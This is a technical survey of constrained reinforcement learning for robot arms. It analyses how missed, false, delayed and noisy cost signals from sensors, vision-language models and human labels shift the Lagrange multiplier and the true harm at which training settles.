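# Noisy, delayed and partially observed cost signals in constrained reinforcement learning for robots

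## Constrained reinforcement learning and the cost signals it depends on

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm. The aim is to earn the most reward while keeping the cost under a limit. The cost is exact in a simulator, but on a physical robot it comes from force sensors, cameras, trained classifiers or people, and any of these can provide it incorrectly, late or not at all.

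For example, a robot arm may have the task of placing glasses and cups on a shelf. Each attempt, or episode, lasts 200 control steps. At each step, the policy, π, turns camera images and joint readings into a motor command. The arm earns a reward of 1 for every object it sets down in the right place. A step is harmful, and has a cost of 1, if the arm strikes, crushes or drops something during it. All other steps have a cost of 0. The operators accept an average of at most 2 harmful steps per episode, so the budget is d = 2.

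### The constrained problem

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function and a budget d. If J_R(π) is the expected total reward of an episode under policy π, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost, the goal is to find the policy with the largest J_R(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ d.

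The general form allows several costs, each with its own budget, and a discount factor γ that gives later steps less weight. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) define the problem this way in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* and use γ = 0.99 in their experiments. The arm has one cost and no discounting, so J_C is the average number of harmful steps. Discounting matters when comparing budgets across papers. At γ = 0.99, a harmful step at the end of a 200-step episode counts for about 0.135 of one at the start, so a discounted budget of 2 can allow more than two harmful steps on average.

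The budget also limits only the average number of harmful steps per episode. If the arm completes 99 episodes without harm and then spends all 200 steps of the hundredth smashing glassware, it averages exactly 2 harmful steps per episode and stays within its budget. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019) noted that a policy can satisfy a constraint in expectation and still violate it at particular moments, so they used a separate constraint for each state. A budget on the average is still the common formulation, and the one used for the arm here.

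A simpler approach is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each harmful step, but someone has to choose the penalty in advance. If it is too small, there are too many breakages, and if it is too large, the arm hardly moves. Bohez and colleagues argue that people find it easier to name an acceptable limit than to tune the penalty by hand. (Their own experiments instead set a minimum reward and minimise the cost, but the mathematics is the same.) A constrained method takes the limit as given and searches for the penalty.

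### The multiplier

The usual way to carry out that search is Lagrangian relaxation, which folds the constraint into the objective:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is a non-negative weight on cost. If a policy exceeds its budget, the bracket is positive, and the minimisation over λ can make the whole expression as low as it likes by raising λ. No such policy can win the maximisation. If a policy stays under budget, the bracket is negative and the minimum lies at λ = 0, where only reward counts. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the same objective and describe how algorithms solve it in practice, by alternating between a step that improves the policy and a step that adjusts λ. The adjustment is

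λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured J_C − d))

where η is a small step size and the measured J_C is the average cost over the latest episodes.

Suppose the arm's λ is 0.50 and η is 0.05. Over ten episodes the system records 35 harmful steps, so the measured J_C is 3.5, which exceeds the budget by 1.5. The update adds 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, and λ becomes 0.575. Suppose also that placing a glass faster gains 0.55 in expected reward but causes one more harmful step. At the old λ, the faster motion had a net value of 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05, so the policy had reason to adopt it. At the new λ, its net value is −0.025, so training pushes the arm towards the slower motion. If the next ten episodes bring only 12 harmful steps, the measured J_C is 1.2, the update subtracts 0.04, and λ falls to 0.535. The faster motion then has a net value of 0.015, so the policy again has a slight reason to adopt it.

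This oscillation of the multiplier is a known weakness of the method, and Tayal and Nambi (2026) list it in *ShieldVLA* among their reasons for seeking an alternative. When the process settles, the measured cost either equals the budget or is below it with λ = 0. The max in the update keeps λ from going negative, because a negative λ would reward the arm for breaking things.

Girstl and colleagues support the procedure by citing a 2019 proof by Paternain and co-workers that a CMDP has no duality gap, meaning that the relaxed problem has the same optimal value as the original. They conclude that the approach reaches the optimal policy in the limit of infinite data. The result applies to whatever cost function the algorithm receives, so if the recorded cost differs from the harm, the optimal policy is the one for the recorded cost.

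Even when every cost is recorded correctly, the measured J_C is an estimate from a handful of episodes. Girstl and colleagues update λ after every episode, so one unlucky episode moves it. Using more episodes reduces this sampling error, but not the error from a sensor that fails to detect the same kind of breakage every time.

### Two uses of the same cost

Training uses cost in two ways. The total over an episode is used to update the multiplier, as above. But the multiplier is one number for the whole task, so it doesn't show which of the 200 commands caused the cost. That information comes from the per-step costs, which are used to train a cost critic, a learned function K(s, a) that predicts the cumulative cost still to come after action a in state s.

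To train the critic, the algorithm adds the cost received at each step to the critic's discounted prediction for the next state and action, then moves the earlier prediction towards that sum. If the gripper closes too hard at step 120 and cracks a glass, the critic first learns to predict a cost for closing the gripper that hard. Over further episodes, the predicted cost spreads back to the fast approach at step 115 that left no time to slow down. In the method of Girstl and colleagues, the agent then picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) − λK(s, a), apart from an occasional random action for exploration. Here Q is the corresponding prediction of future reward. Bohez and colleagues also learn the values of reward and cost separately.

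Some algorithms train a single value function on reward minus λ times cost, without a separate cost critic. Girstl and colleagues built such a version as a baseline and note that the whole function has to adapt whenever λ changes by much, which is slow. The per-step costs matter just as much here, since they are part of the reward that the function learns to predict.

The two uses depend on different features of the record, so an error can affect one without affecting the other. Suppose the glass cracks at step 120 and the system logs the cost at step 200 of the same episode. The total is still 1, so λ is updated correctly. However, the critic receives the cost with the episode's last command, which was probably a harmless withdrawal of the arm, and must learn from many episodes that the damage occurred 80 steps earlier.

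The opposite case arises if a camera checks for damage only on every second step, whatever the arm is doing, and so catches half of the harmful steps on average. The critic then predicts about half the true cost for every action, so it still ranks actions correctly from safest to most harmful, and doubling λ would restore the right balance between reward and harm. Doubling λ would not correct the measured total, however, which is also halved. An arm with 4 harmful steps per episode has a measured cost of 2, which exactly meets the budget, so the update does not raise λ any further.

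### Why costs in a simulator are exact

To produce each step, a physics simulator must compute where every object is and which objects are touching. Contacts, positions and object states are therefore already in the program's memory, and a cost function can read them with a few lines of code, without a sensor.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) trained a robot policy on costs of this kind. The policy was a vision-language-action model, a neural network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Its tasks were to find an object in a house, pick one up, or do both, in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished rooms. Five rules defined unsafe behaviour. The dangerous-equipment rule checks whether any object whose state has changed is on a list of hazards and in contact with the robot. The corner rule counts reachable and unreachable map points around the robot and records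 a violation if the robot collides where too few are reachable. The blind-spot rule applies when the robot hits something that it saw earlier but no longer has in view. The simulator can look up the information for these checks, but each would be a separate perception problem on a physical robot.

Zhang and colleagues used cost in both ways described above. They trained the policy with estimates of how much each action added to future cost, and they used the total cost to adjust λ, which started at 0.001 and had a step size of 0.035. They set the budget at 20% of the cost that FLaRe, a method that trains for task success alone, reached by the end of its training. For the object-finding task, the budget was about 2.3 violations. In testing, the constrained policy averaged 1.85 violations per episode, compared with 12.36 for FLaRe, and succeeded slightly more often (86.5% versus 82.2%). Across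 the three tasks, they report an average cost reduction of 83.58%.

They also tested whether the multiplier λ needed to adapt during training. Among policies that met the same cost limit, the one trained with an adaptive λ succeeded more often than any trained with a fixed penalty. This is decent evidence for the constrained approach, at least when the cost is exact. In this test, the multiplier was adjusted using the same violations that the final evaluation counted.

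These costs are exact only in the sense that the simulator applies the rules without error. People wrote the rules, and a rule can fail to match what anyone cares about. Zhang and colleagues gave every violation a cost of 1 regardless of severity, though they acknowledge that breaking laboratory glassware is worse than dropping a cup at home. They partly checked the rules' coverage by having GPT-4 propose new categories of unsafe behaviour from recorded runs; the original five rules already caught more than 95% of the violations in each new category. They also had to choose when to assign the cost of a violation that spans several steps, as with the blind spot. Their code assigns it all to the last step of the violating segment, and they leave a better assignment to future work. This preserves the total cost but may give the critic a misleading signal, as with the glass whose cost arrives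 at step 200.

Zhang and colleagues later ran a trained policy on a physical two-armed robot. The costs that had shaped it came from the simulator.

### True cost and observed cost

A robot in a real kitchen has no variable it can read to find out that a glass has cracked. Tayal and Nambi write that safety labels for every step are generally unavailable to robots that work from images. Two methods train the learner on estimates of the harm instead. Tayal and Nambi use scores from a vision-language model, which rates each camera frame for such things as distance to the nearest obstacle, and they calibrate the scores against a single yes-or-no label per episode. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses costs that a learned video model of the world predicts for a robot's future actions.

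We therefore need to distinguish the true cost from the observed cost. The true cost is the harm that occurred, whether or not anything recorded it. The observed cost is the number that the learning algorithm receives instead. In SafeVLA's simulator the two are the same if we accept the rules as the definition of harm. On a robot they can differ in four ways.

| Fault | What the learner receives | Example with the arm |
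|---|---|---|
| Missed event | 0 for a harmful step | The gripper chips the base of a glass, out of the camera's sight, and the system logs a safe step |
| False alarm | 1 for a harmless step | A cup lands firmly but undamaged, and the force reading crosses the alarm threshold |
| Late cost | The right value, after a delay | An inspector finds the crack that evening, after the arm has run 30 more episodes |
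| Unobserved cost | No value at all | Nobody ever inspects the glasses at the back of the shelf |

The miss rate m is the probability that the system records a harmful step as harmless, and the false-alarm rate f is the probability that it records a harmless step as harmful. They need separate symbols because they apply to different numbers of steps. An arm exactly on budget takes 2 harmful steps and 198 harmless ones per episode. With a miss rate of 1%, the system misses one harmful step every fifty episodes, while a false-alarm rate of 1% adds about two false ones to every episode, enough to use up the entire budget.

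It is useful to measure delay in both control steps and updates of λ. A lag of a few control steps in a force sensor barely changes the episode's total cost, but it shifts the cost to the wrong command. The inspector's evening report may arrive after several updates of λ, when the policy that cracked the glass is no longer the one in training.

An unobserved cost is different from a recorded zero, but software can easily treat them the same. A program that fills empty entries with 0 records every uninspected glass as undamaged, so any breakage among them is missed. If the program leaves those entries empty, the learner at least has a record of which costs are missing.

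The multiplier update compares d with the observed total cost and has no term for the true cost, so under any of the four faults it cannot be used to tell whether a policy that meets the budget on observed cost also meets it on true cost. The arm would have an observed average cost of 2 per episode if it caused 4 harmful steps and the camera caught half of them. It would have the same average if it did no harm and an oversensitive force sensor raised two false alarms per episode. In the first case the arm causes twice as many harmful steps as its owners agreed to, and in the second it may be working more slowly than it needs to.

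## How accurately and how quickly robot sensors report harmful events

To measure m, f and the delay of a real sensor, researchers need to know when the harm occurred. They usually stage it, for example by driving an arm into a fixed post, and compare the detector's output with a second instrument or with the obstacle's known position. They also run the robot with nothing in its way and count the alarms. Most of this work comes from collision detection, which aims to stop the robot, so the published rates must be converted before they can describe a cost signal. Some studies report missed trials, others report false alarms per work cycle or the share of time spent in alarm, and few report errors per control step.

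Delays also need to be converted into control steps. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Safe Control with Force Sensing*, trained an arm to push a block in 20-second simulated episodes of 200 steps, or 100 ms per step. If the shelf-stacking arm runs at that rate, a detector with a 47 ms delay reports an event within the same step or the next one. On a robot that receives a command every 4 ms, the same delay lasts about 12 steps.

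### Force-torque sensors at the wrist

A wrist force-torque sensor sits between the arm's last joint and the gripper. It measures force along three axes and torque about each of them, and a rule turns the reading into a cost. Lin and colleagues subtracted 0.2 from the reward whenever the reading reached 50 N and otherwise ignored it, because force and touch sensors are difficult to calibrate. Besides a limit on peak force, *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) lists limits on how fast the force changes and on the impulse, which is the force added up over the duration of the contact. A sharp knock that cracks a glass can have a high peak and a small impulse, so a rule based on impulse alone might miss it.

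The sensor also registers the weight and inertia of everything beyond it. A 1 kg gripper puts about 10 N on the sensor when it hangs still, and another 5 N when the arm accelerates it at 5 m/s². Software can subtract the weight if the mass is known. *Research on Robot Collision Response Based on Human–Robot Collaboration* ran this correction at the start of each experiment. If the gripper then picks up a 300 g glass, the correction is off by 3 N. A constant error, or bias, shifts the effective limit. If the sensor reads 5 N too low, a 50 N rule triggers only at 55 N. Drift is a bias that changes slowly, for example as the sensor warms up. The sensor also misses most contacts on the arm's own side of the wrist, such as an elbow that hits the shelf.

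In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded wrist forces 250 times a second while a robot took small objects from people's hands. Over 360 handovers with 12 participants, every peak force was below 10 N, and 95% were below 7 N. Their safety limit was 50 N, so a cost based on that limit would always have been zero. The low forces are a good result for the policy but little evidence of the sensor's accuracy, because no contact came near the limit and the only force measurements came from the wrist sensor itself. They give no figures for the sensor's bias, drift or delay. Researchers have tested joint-based detectors more thoroughly.

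### Collision detection from joint torques and motor currents

Many arms have no wrist sensor, so their software infers contact from joint torques. It calculates the torque each motor should need for the arm's current motion and subtracts this from the torque measured by joint sensors or estimated from motor currents. The usual rule, which *A Contact-Driven Framework for Manipulating in the Blind* (2025) uses, is to declare a collision when this difference, called the residual, exceeds a tuned threshold.

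The residual is rarely zero, because no model captures a robot's friction and mass perfectly. *An Adaptive External Torque Estimation Algorithm for Collision Detection in Robotic Arms* (Yan, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of estimating external torque on a Franka arm, which has a torque sensor in every joint. All four gave biased estimates when nothing was touching the arm. Yan and colleagues warn that sudden jumps in the estimate can be mistaken for collisions, although they judged the errors in their own test small enough to make this unlikely.

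In *Servo Collision Detection Control System Based on Robot Dynamics*, Xiang, Chen and Jiang (2025) measured false alarms at several thresholds on an industrial robot with a 50 kg load. They ran the robot once without a collision, noted the largest residual, and set the threshold at a percentage of it. At 105%, the detector raised false alarms within ten collision-free cycles, and the researchers rejected that setting. At 110% it raised two in 100 cycles, and at 115% it raised none in several hundred. The detector reported every staged collision at all of these thresholds and at 120%. Xiang and colleagues recommend 120% because residuals grow as the robot wears and warms up. They acknowledge that detection is a little slower at that setting, but they don't give timings.

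These counts are fairly small. The test at 105% covered only ten cycles, and 300 cycles without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about one in a hundred. A large industrial robot also produces a stronger signal when it runs into an obstacle than a household arm does when it nudges a glass.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoPRE*, tested the detection of such weak contacts on two arms without dedicated force sensors. Their detector learns the expected torque from contact-free recordings. It leaves the most recent measurements out of the prediction so that a contact cannot raise the expected torque along with the measured one. Each arm pushed five stacks of books at three speeds, three times each, for 45 trials. A detection counted if it came within half a second of the expected contact, or five steps of the shelf-stacking arm. On the arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid,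 the new detector caught 82.2% of the contacts. It caught all of them with the heaviest stack, which took 5.5 N to start sliding, but only 55.6% with the lightest, which took 1.5 N. A detector based on a standard dynamics model caught 42.2% overall, and one based on an earlier neural network caught 16.3%.

Zhu and colleagues measured false alarms on the same robot. They set each detector's threshold so that it was in alarm for at most 1% of contact-free time in the calibration recordings. On fresh recordings of the same motion, the new detector was in alarm 1.37% of the time. If every step in alarm counted as a cost, that rate alone would add about 2.7 false costs per episode and put the shelf-stacking arm over its budget.

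### The threshold trade-off

A detector's designer can usually adjust the detection threshold and how heavily the signal is smoothed before it is compared with that threshold. A lower threshold allows the detector to pick up weaker contacts and respond sooner, and lighter smoothing lets the signal rise faster after an impact. Both changes also let more noise cross the threshold, which causes more false alarms.

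*Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (Mohammad, Piosik and colleagues, 2025) measured how the two interact. The researchers used a planar parallel robot, in which three motorised legs move one platform. They staged collisions with the platform and with the links of a leg, as well as a clamping contact in which a leg closed on an object. They detected contacts with a momentum observer, which estimates external force by comparing the robot's momentum with the momentum that its motors should have produced. A lower observer gain smooths the estimate more. For each gain, they set the threshold at twice the largest force estimated during a contact-free run. The table gives the time to detection in milliseconds, with a dash where the paper lists none.

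| Gain (1/s) | Threshold (N) | Platform collision | First-link collision | Second-link collision | Clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 34 | 41 |
| 100 | 22 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 41 |
| 135 | 29 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 47 |
| 200 | 43 | 6 | 11 | – | – |
| 500 | 108 | 6 | – | – | – |

Raising the gain from 20 to 100 cut the delay for all three collisions. Above that, the extra noise pushed the threshold up so far that the detector became no faster and began to miss contacts. (The robot started its stop when the lowest-gain observer fired, so the force may not have risen much further in the cases with a dash.)

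A short calculation shows why this happens. If a constant force F begins suddenly, the observer's estimate after t seconds is F(1 − e^(−kt)), where k is the gain. For a force of 50 N and a gain of 20, the estimate crosses the 13 N threshold after about 15 ms. At a gain of 100, it crosses the 22 N threshold after 6 ms, and at 200 it takes 10 ms to cross the 43 N threshold. At 500, it never reaches the 108 N threshold, because the estimate cannot exceed the applied 50 N.

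Better sensing can reduce the delay without this penalty. When Mohammad and colleagues added an inexpensive accelerometer and gyroscope unit to the platform, detection time at the same 29 N threshold fell from 6 ms to 3 ms for the platform collision and from 47 ms to 39 ms for clamping. They report delays at thresholds meant to prevent false alarms but no measured false-alarm rate, while Xiang and colleagues report false-alarm rates but no delays. The two robots are too different to combine the results into one curve.

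The thresholds in the table are for detecting contact, which is not always harmful. All of them are below 110 N, the lowest limit that Mohammad and colleagues cite from ISO/TS 15066, a safety specification for robots that work beside people. The shelf-stacking arm has to touch the shelf every time it puts down a cup, so a cost of 1 for every detected contact would penalise each correct placement. The system therefore needs another rule to distinguish intended contact from harmful contact, and a collision-detection study does not measure the errors that rule will make.

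### Cameras and vision-language models

Software that uses a camera has to infer contact from how the scene looks. A classifier labels a frame or a short clip, and a label such as "collision" becomes a cost of 1. Lighting, blocked views and the time between frames affect the result. At 30 frames a second, frames are 33 ms apart, so the camera can miss a knock that lasts 10 ms, although a glass that topples afterwards will still be visible.

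When Lin and colleagues moved their block-pushing policy to a real arm, changes in lighting sometimes put the camera's estimate of the block's position off by more than 2 cm, and the system could not tell this error from real movement. The gripper moved back and forth near the block without pushing it. The same errors would have falsely triggered a cost for disturbing objects. They also report that vision often fails when something blocks the view.

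Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can act as classifiers without special training, and Tayal and Nambi's method already takes its cost scores from one. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) tested how well three such models recognise collisions. They simulated a robot and a person sharing a home, so the simulator provided the correct answers. They showed each model clips of three moments, and one task was to label each clip as safe, a collision with the surroundings or a collision with the person.

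On average, the models correctly labelled only 39% of collisions with the person and 21% of collisions with the surroundings. Some errors confused one kind of collision with the other, so the models missed fewer collisions entirely than these figures suggest. They also falsely reported a collision in 24% of the ordinary safe clips and in 21% of the clips where the robot and person came close without touching. For the shelf-stacking arm, the most worrying figure is the 21% accuracy on collisions with the surroundings, which are its main risk. Newer models may well do better.

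In a second task, the models had to warn of a collision up to about a second ahead. With colour images from the robot's arm camera and the person's viewpoint, GPT-5.5 gave a false warning on 77.3% of near misses, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 64.0% and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on 34.0%. A map of the scene from above cut these rates to 34.0%, 28.0% and 6.0%. But with the map, the models were much worse at recognising collisions already under way, because a map of positions doesn't show whether two surfaces are touching. A cost signal depends mainly on recognising harm that has occurred, so a low false-warning rate is a poor guide for choosing the input.

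### Human labels

People can label the same recordings, and a label of "collision" or "damage" becomes the cost. Wang and colleagues had one expert label 900 of their clips without seeing the answers. The expert did better than every model on both tasks. With all the camera views, the expert gave a false warning on 22.2% of near misses, less than a third of the rate for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

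Collisions with the surroundings were difficult for the expert too. With only the arm camera and the person's viewpoint, the expert's F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms, was 34.2%. Wang and colleagues explain that no camera covers the robot's whole body and that a light contact leaves no visible trace. Even a more careful annotator would miss events that the images don't show. The test used only one annotator, so it also doesn't measure how often two people would disagree.

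There are few measurements of how late human labels arrive, and the delay depends mostly on how people organise the work. If someone labels each episode only after watching all of it, they report a breakage in the first step at least 20 seconds late at the shelf-stacking arm's rate. Reviewing the day's recordings in the evening, like the inspector's check of the glasses, adds hours to the delay.

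### Errors that depend on the robot's behaviour

Measurements suggest that a detector's errors depend on the robot's posture and motion, so a single miss rate and a single false-alarm rate may not describe it well. *Learning-Enhanced Observer for Sensorless Task-Null-Space Compliant Control* (2026) reports that when a real Franka arm moved in a circle with nothing touching it, the momentum observer's output depended strongly on the arm's posture, although the same observer had performed well in simulation. Xiang and colleagues found the largest residuals while their robot was speeding up or slowing down.

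Proximity sensors, which detect objects before contact, show similar patterns. *Efficient Detection of Objects Near a Robot Manipulator via Miniature Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2025) describes optical sensors that sometimes mistake the robot's own body for an obstacle. In a test at 1,000 random arm positions, this happened more often when the reference recordings were spaced farther apart across the arm's range of positions. Detection can also depend on the object's material. *Design, Validation, and Metrological Limits of Biofidelic Instrumentation in PFL Collaborative Robotics*, a review, describes an electrical sensor that detects a human body up to 120 mm away but practically cannot detect a plastic crate.

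Clustered errors are harder to filter out than independent ones. Zhu and colleagues raise an alarm only after three consecutive samples cross the threshold. If noise pushed each sample over independently 5% of the time, the chance that any given three in a row all cross would be 1 in 8,000. But if an awkward posture keeps the residual high for half a second, all three samples cross together, and the rule does little to prevent a false alarm.

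The miss rate can also change while the detector stays the same. On the G1 arm, the new detector missed none of the contacts with the heaviest stack and 44.4% of those with the lightest. If a policy shifted during training from contacts like those with the heaviest stack to contacts like those with the lightest, the recorded cost would fall by 44.4%, even if both kinds were harmful and the number of contacts stayed the same. Light contacts can be harmful, for example when a light touch tips over a glass. Training can therefore lower the observed cost without lowering the true cost.

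None of these studies measured error rates while a policy was training against the detector. Xiang and colleagues set their threshold from one run of a motion that the robot then repeated. Mohammad and colleagues used one contact-free path, and Mulkana and colleagues tested a finished policy. A policy in training changes its motions as it learns, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that new motions may alter the false-alarm rate.

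Their tests on the second arm, an ARX L5, suggest how much this could matter. They first set thresholds that gave no false alarms on contact-free runs of the pushing motion, then set them again after adding a recording with varied poses, directions and speeds. The new detector still caught 74.1% of the contacts, while the two comparison detectors caught none because their thresholds had to be set so high.

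## Theory: what missed, false and noisy costs do to the multiplier and the constraint

Error rates that change with the robot's motion are hard to analyse, so we first assume that the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f are the same whatever the arm does. One formula then gives the amount of true harm at which training settles.

### Fixed miss and false-alarm rates

Take an episode of T steps, N of them harmful. The system records each harmful step with probability 1 − m, which contributes (1 − m)N to the expected observed cost. Each of the other T − N steps raises a false alarm with probability f, which contributes f(T − N). Together:

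expected observed cost = (1 − m)N + f(T − N) = fT + (1 − f − m)N

If N varies from one episode to the next, the formula still holds with the average of N in its place.

The errors change the observed cost in two ways. False alarms add a constant fT, even if the arm does no harm. Misses and false alarms also reduce the slope, which is the rise in observed cost for each additional harmful step, from 1 with a perfect detector to 1 − f − m. If f + m equals 1, the slope is zero and the observed cost is the same whatever the arm does.

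As long as faster work earns more reward and causes more harm, λ stops moving when the observed cost equals the budget. Setting the formula equal to d and solving for N gives the true harm at that point:

N = (d − fT) / (1 − f − m)

For the shelf-stacking arm, T is 200 and d is 2. With m = 0.4 and no false alarms, N = 2/0.6, or about 3.3, so the arm causes two-thirds more harm than its operators allowed.

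| Miss rate m | False-alarm rate f | Observed cost if the arm does no harm | True harmful steps when the observed cost is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.02 | 4.0 | None |

The settling point is far more sensitive to f than to m, since there are about a hundred harmless steps for every harmful one. Raising m from 0.40 to 0.41 moves the settling point from 3.33 to 3.39, while raising f from 0 to 0.01 moves it from 3.33 to 0.

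At a false-alarm rate of f = 0.004, the two kinds of error happen to cancel, and the arm settles at the intended 2 harmful steps. Halving f to 0.002 without changing the miss rate would raise this to 2.7, so a better detector would lead to more breakages.

The recorded costs give little sign that anything is wrong. If harmful steps are rare and independent of one another, an arm that causes 3.3 of them with 40% missed produces almost the same pattern of recorded counts as an arm that causes 2 with none missed. Only a second source of information, such as an inspection of the glasses, can distinguish the two. (Operators who know m and f can invert the formula to estimate N.)

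### False alarms that use up the budget

With m = 0.4 and f = 0.01, false alarms alone produce an observed cost of 2, so the arm stays within budget only if it does no harm. The multiplier keeps rising as long as any harm remains. If every useful motion carries some risk, only a policy that holds the arm still satisfies the constraint.

With f = 0.02, even a motionless arm has an observed cost of 4, which exceeds the budget by 2. At the earlier step size of η = 0.05, each update therefore adds at least 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 to λ, whatever the policy does. After 100 updates, λ has risen from 0.5 to at least 10.5. An extra harmful step adds 0.58 to the observed cost, so the objective now subtracts at least 0.58 × 10.5, or about 6.1, for it, and the arm would give up six correctly placed glasses to avoid one knock.

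Such a rise can destabilize training, as Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) found in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained video game characters to reach a goal while limiting how often certain events could happen. In one test, they imposed an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, for the first 7.5 million of 10 million steps. The multiplier kept growing, the critic's error diverged, and the character's performance collapsed.

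They fix this by normalising the weights on reward and on all the costs so that they add up to 1. A multiplier can then approach 1 but not exceed it, and training in the same test remained stable. For an arm with f = 0.02, normalisation would prevent the numerical collapse, but the observed cost of a motionless arm would still be 4. The weight on cost would approach 1 and the weight on reward would approach 0, so the reward for stacking would have almost no effect on training.

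Roy and colleagues state each limit as a share of steps, which can be compared directly with a false-alarm rate. In these terms, the arm's budget of 2 in 200 steps is a limit of 1%, and a false-alarm rate of 1% or more uses it up, however long the episode is. Several of Roy and colleagues' limits are also 1%, and one is 0.1%. Their costs came from a game engine and were exact, but a physical sensor would need a false-alarm rate well below those limits.

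When the arm can end an episode early, false alarms give it a reason to do so, because each further step adds an expected penalty of λf. With λ = 10.5 and f = 0.02, stopping 50 steps early avoids an expected penalty of 10.5, which is more than the arm can earn by placing ten glasses. Roy and colleagues mention the general problem that penalties teach an agent to end its episodes as soon as possible. In episodes of fixed length, a constant false-alarm rate adds the same fT to every policy's cost, so it does not change which policy looks safest.

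### Zero-mean noise in the basic update

Misses and false alarms usually shift the average, but other errors have a mean of zero and leave it unchanged. For example, a force reading may be 1 N too high at one moment and 1 N too low at the next, and the average cost of ten episodes may be above or below the expected cost.

In the basic update, λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured J_C − d)), such noise averages out while λ stays above zero, so the expected change in λ is still η(J_C − d). At zero, the max cuts off the downward moves and keeps the upward ones, so noise pushes λ up a little. This push shrinks with the step size η, because η multiplies the noise.

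The drawback is random variation in λ. If harmful steps occur independently, the count for an arm that averages 2 per episode has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Updating λ after every episode then moves it by about 0.07 at random, while averaging over ten episodes reduces the random movement to about 0.02. In the earlier example, the faster motion stopped being worthwhile once λ passed 0.55, only 0.05 above its starting value, so a random change of 0.07 after one unlucky episode could have reversed the decision.

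A larger batch of data reduces the variance but has drawbacks, which Roy and colleagues describe. Their learning algorithm normally updates the policy after every step. Updating the multiplier that often from fresh data would base each update on a single observation. Freezing the policy until a large batch was complete would make the data accurate but slow down learning. They tried updating the multiplier very often from a large set of recent steps, many of which came from older versions of the policy. In preliminary experiments, this made the multiplier overshoot and kept it from settling.

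Roy and colleagues used two different compromises. In a small arena, they updated the policy every 200 steps and the multiplier every 2,000, so each multiplier update used data from about ten successive policies. In a much larger game world, they updated the multiplier at every step from the latest 5,000 steps, with a step size 600 times smaller. For the shelf-stacking arm, 2,000 steps are ten episodes and 5,000 are 25, so the standard error of the measured cost would be about 0.45 harmful steps in the first case and 0.28 in the second. Roy and colleagues chose these settings by trial and did not measure the effect of batch size separately, so the numbers are examples rather than recommendations.

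### How noise turns into bias

Zero-mean noise stops being harmless when the algorithm applies a cut-off to a noisy number before averaging it. One place where this happens is in augmented Lagrangian methods, which let the policy respond to a violation immediately, before λ has had time to climb. Writing [x]₊ for max(0, x), the weight that these methods put on cost is

w = [λ + ρ(measured J_C − d)]₊

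where ρ is a fixed positive number. The policy trains against w, and λ then moves part of the way towards w. Making the training steps smaller does not shrink the noise inside the brackets, because ρ stays the same.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium bias and convergence in augmented primal—dual dynamics with sampled constraints*, work out the resulting error. Let s be the exact value inside the brackets and ε the zero-mean noise added to it. The average error in w is

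b(s) = E[s + ε]₊ − [s]₊ = (E|s + ε| − |s|)/2 ≥ 0

A simple case shows why the bias is never negative. If s is 0 and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the exact weight is 0, but the noisy weight is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5. The cut-off removes the negative errors that would have balanced the positive ones. The bias disappears only if s + ε always stays on the same side of zero.

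For Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, the bias is τφ(|s|/τ) − |s|Φ(−|s|/τ), where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The bias is largest at s = 0, where it equals τ/√(2π), or about 0.40τ. It falls to 0.08τ at s = τ and to less than 0.01τ at s = 2τ.

If the arm has ρ = 1, a true multiplier of 0.5 and a policy exactly on budget, then s = 0.5. If we also treat the sampling error as Gaussian, a measurement from ten episodes gives τ = 0.45 and a bias of about 0.03. A single episode gives τ = 1.4 and a bias of about 0.35, which raises the weight on cost by 70%.

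Liu and colleagues then show that this bias can lead training to settle in the wrong place. Their example is to minimise x²/2 − hx while keeping x at or below 0, where h is positive. Without the constraint, the best x would be h, so the correct solution sits at the limit, with x = 0 and a multiplier of h. They add noise of +τ or −τ to the measured constraint, with τ larger than h, and set ρ = 1. When the exact value s = λ + x lies between −τ and τ, the noisy weight is s + τ half of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is (λ + x + τ)/2. At rest, λ must equal this average weight, and x must equal h minus the weight. It follows that x + λ = h, and therefore

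λ = (h + τ)/2 and x = (h − τ)/2

Since τ is larger than h, x is below the limit even though the multiplier is positive, which cannot happen at a correct solution. The point is also stable, so the average dynamics bring λ and x back to it after a small disturbance. Liu and colleagues simulated h = 1 and τ = 2 in 32 runs of 20,000 updates, and x ended at −0.497 on average, close to the predicted −0.5.

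Unlike a missed event, this error makes the system too cautious. An arm affected by it would break fewer glasses than its budget allows and work more slowly than it needs to.

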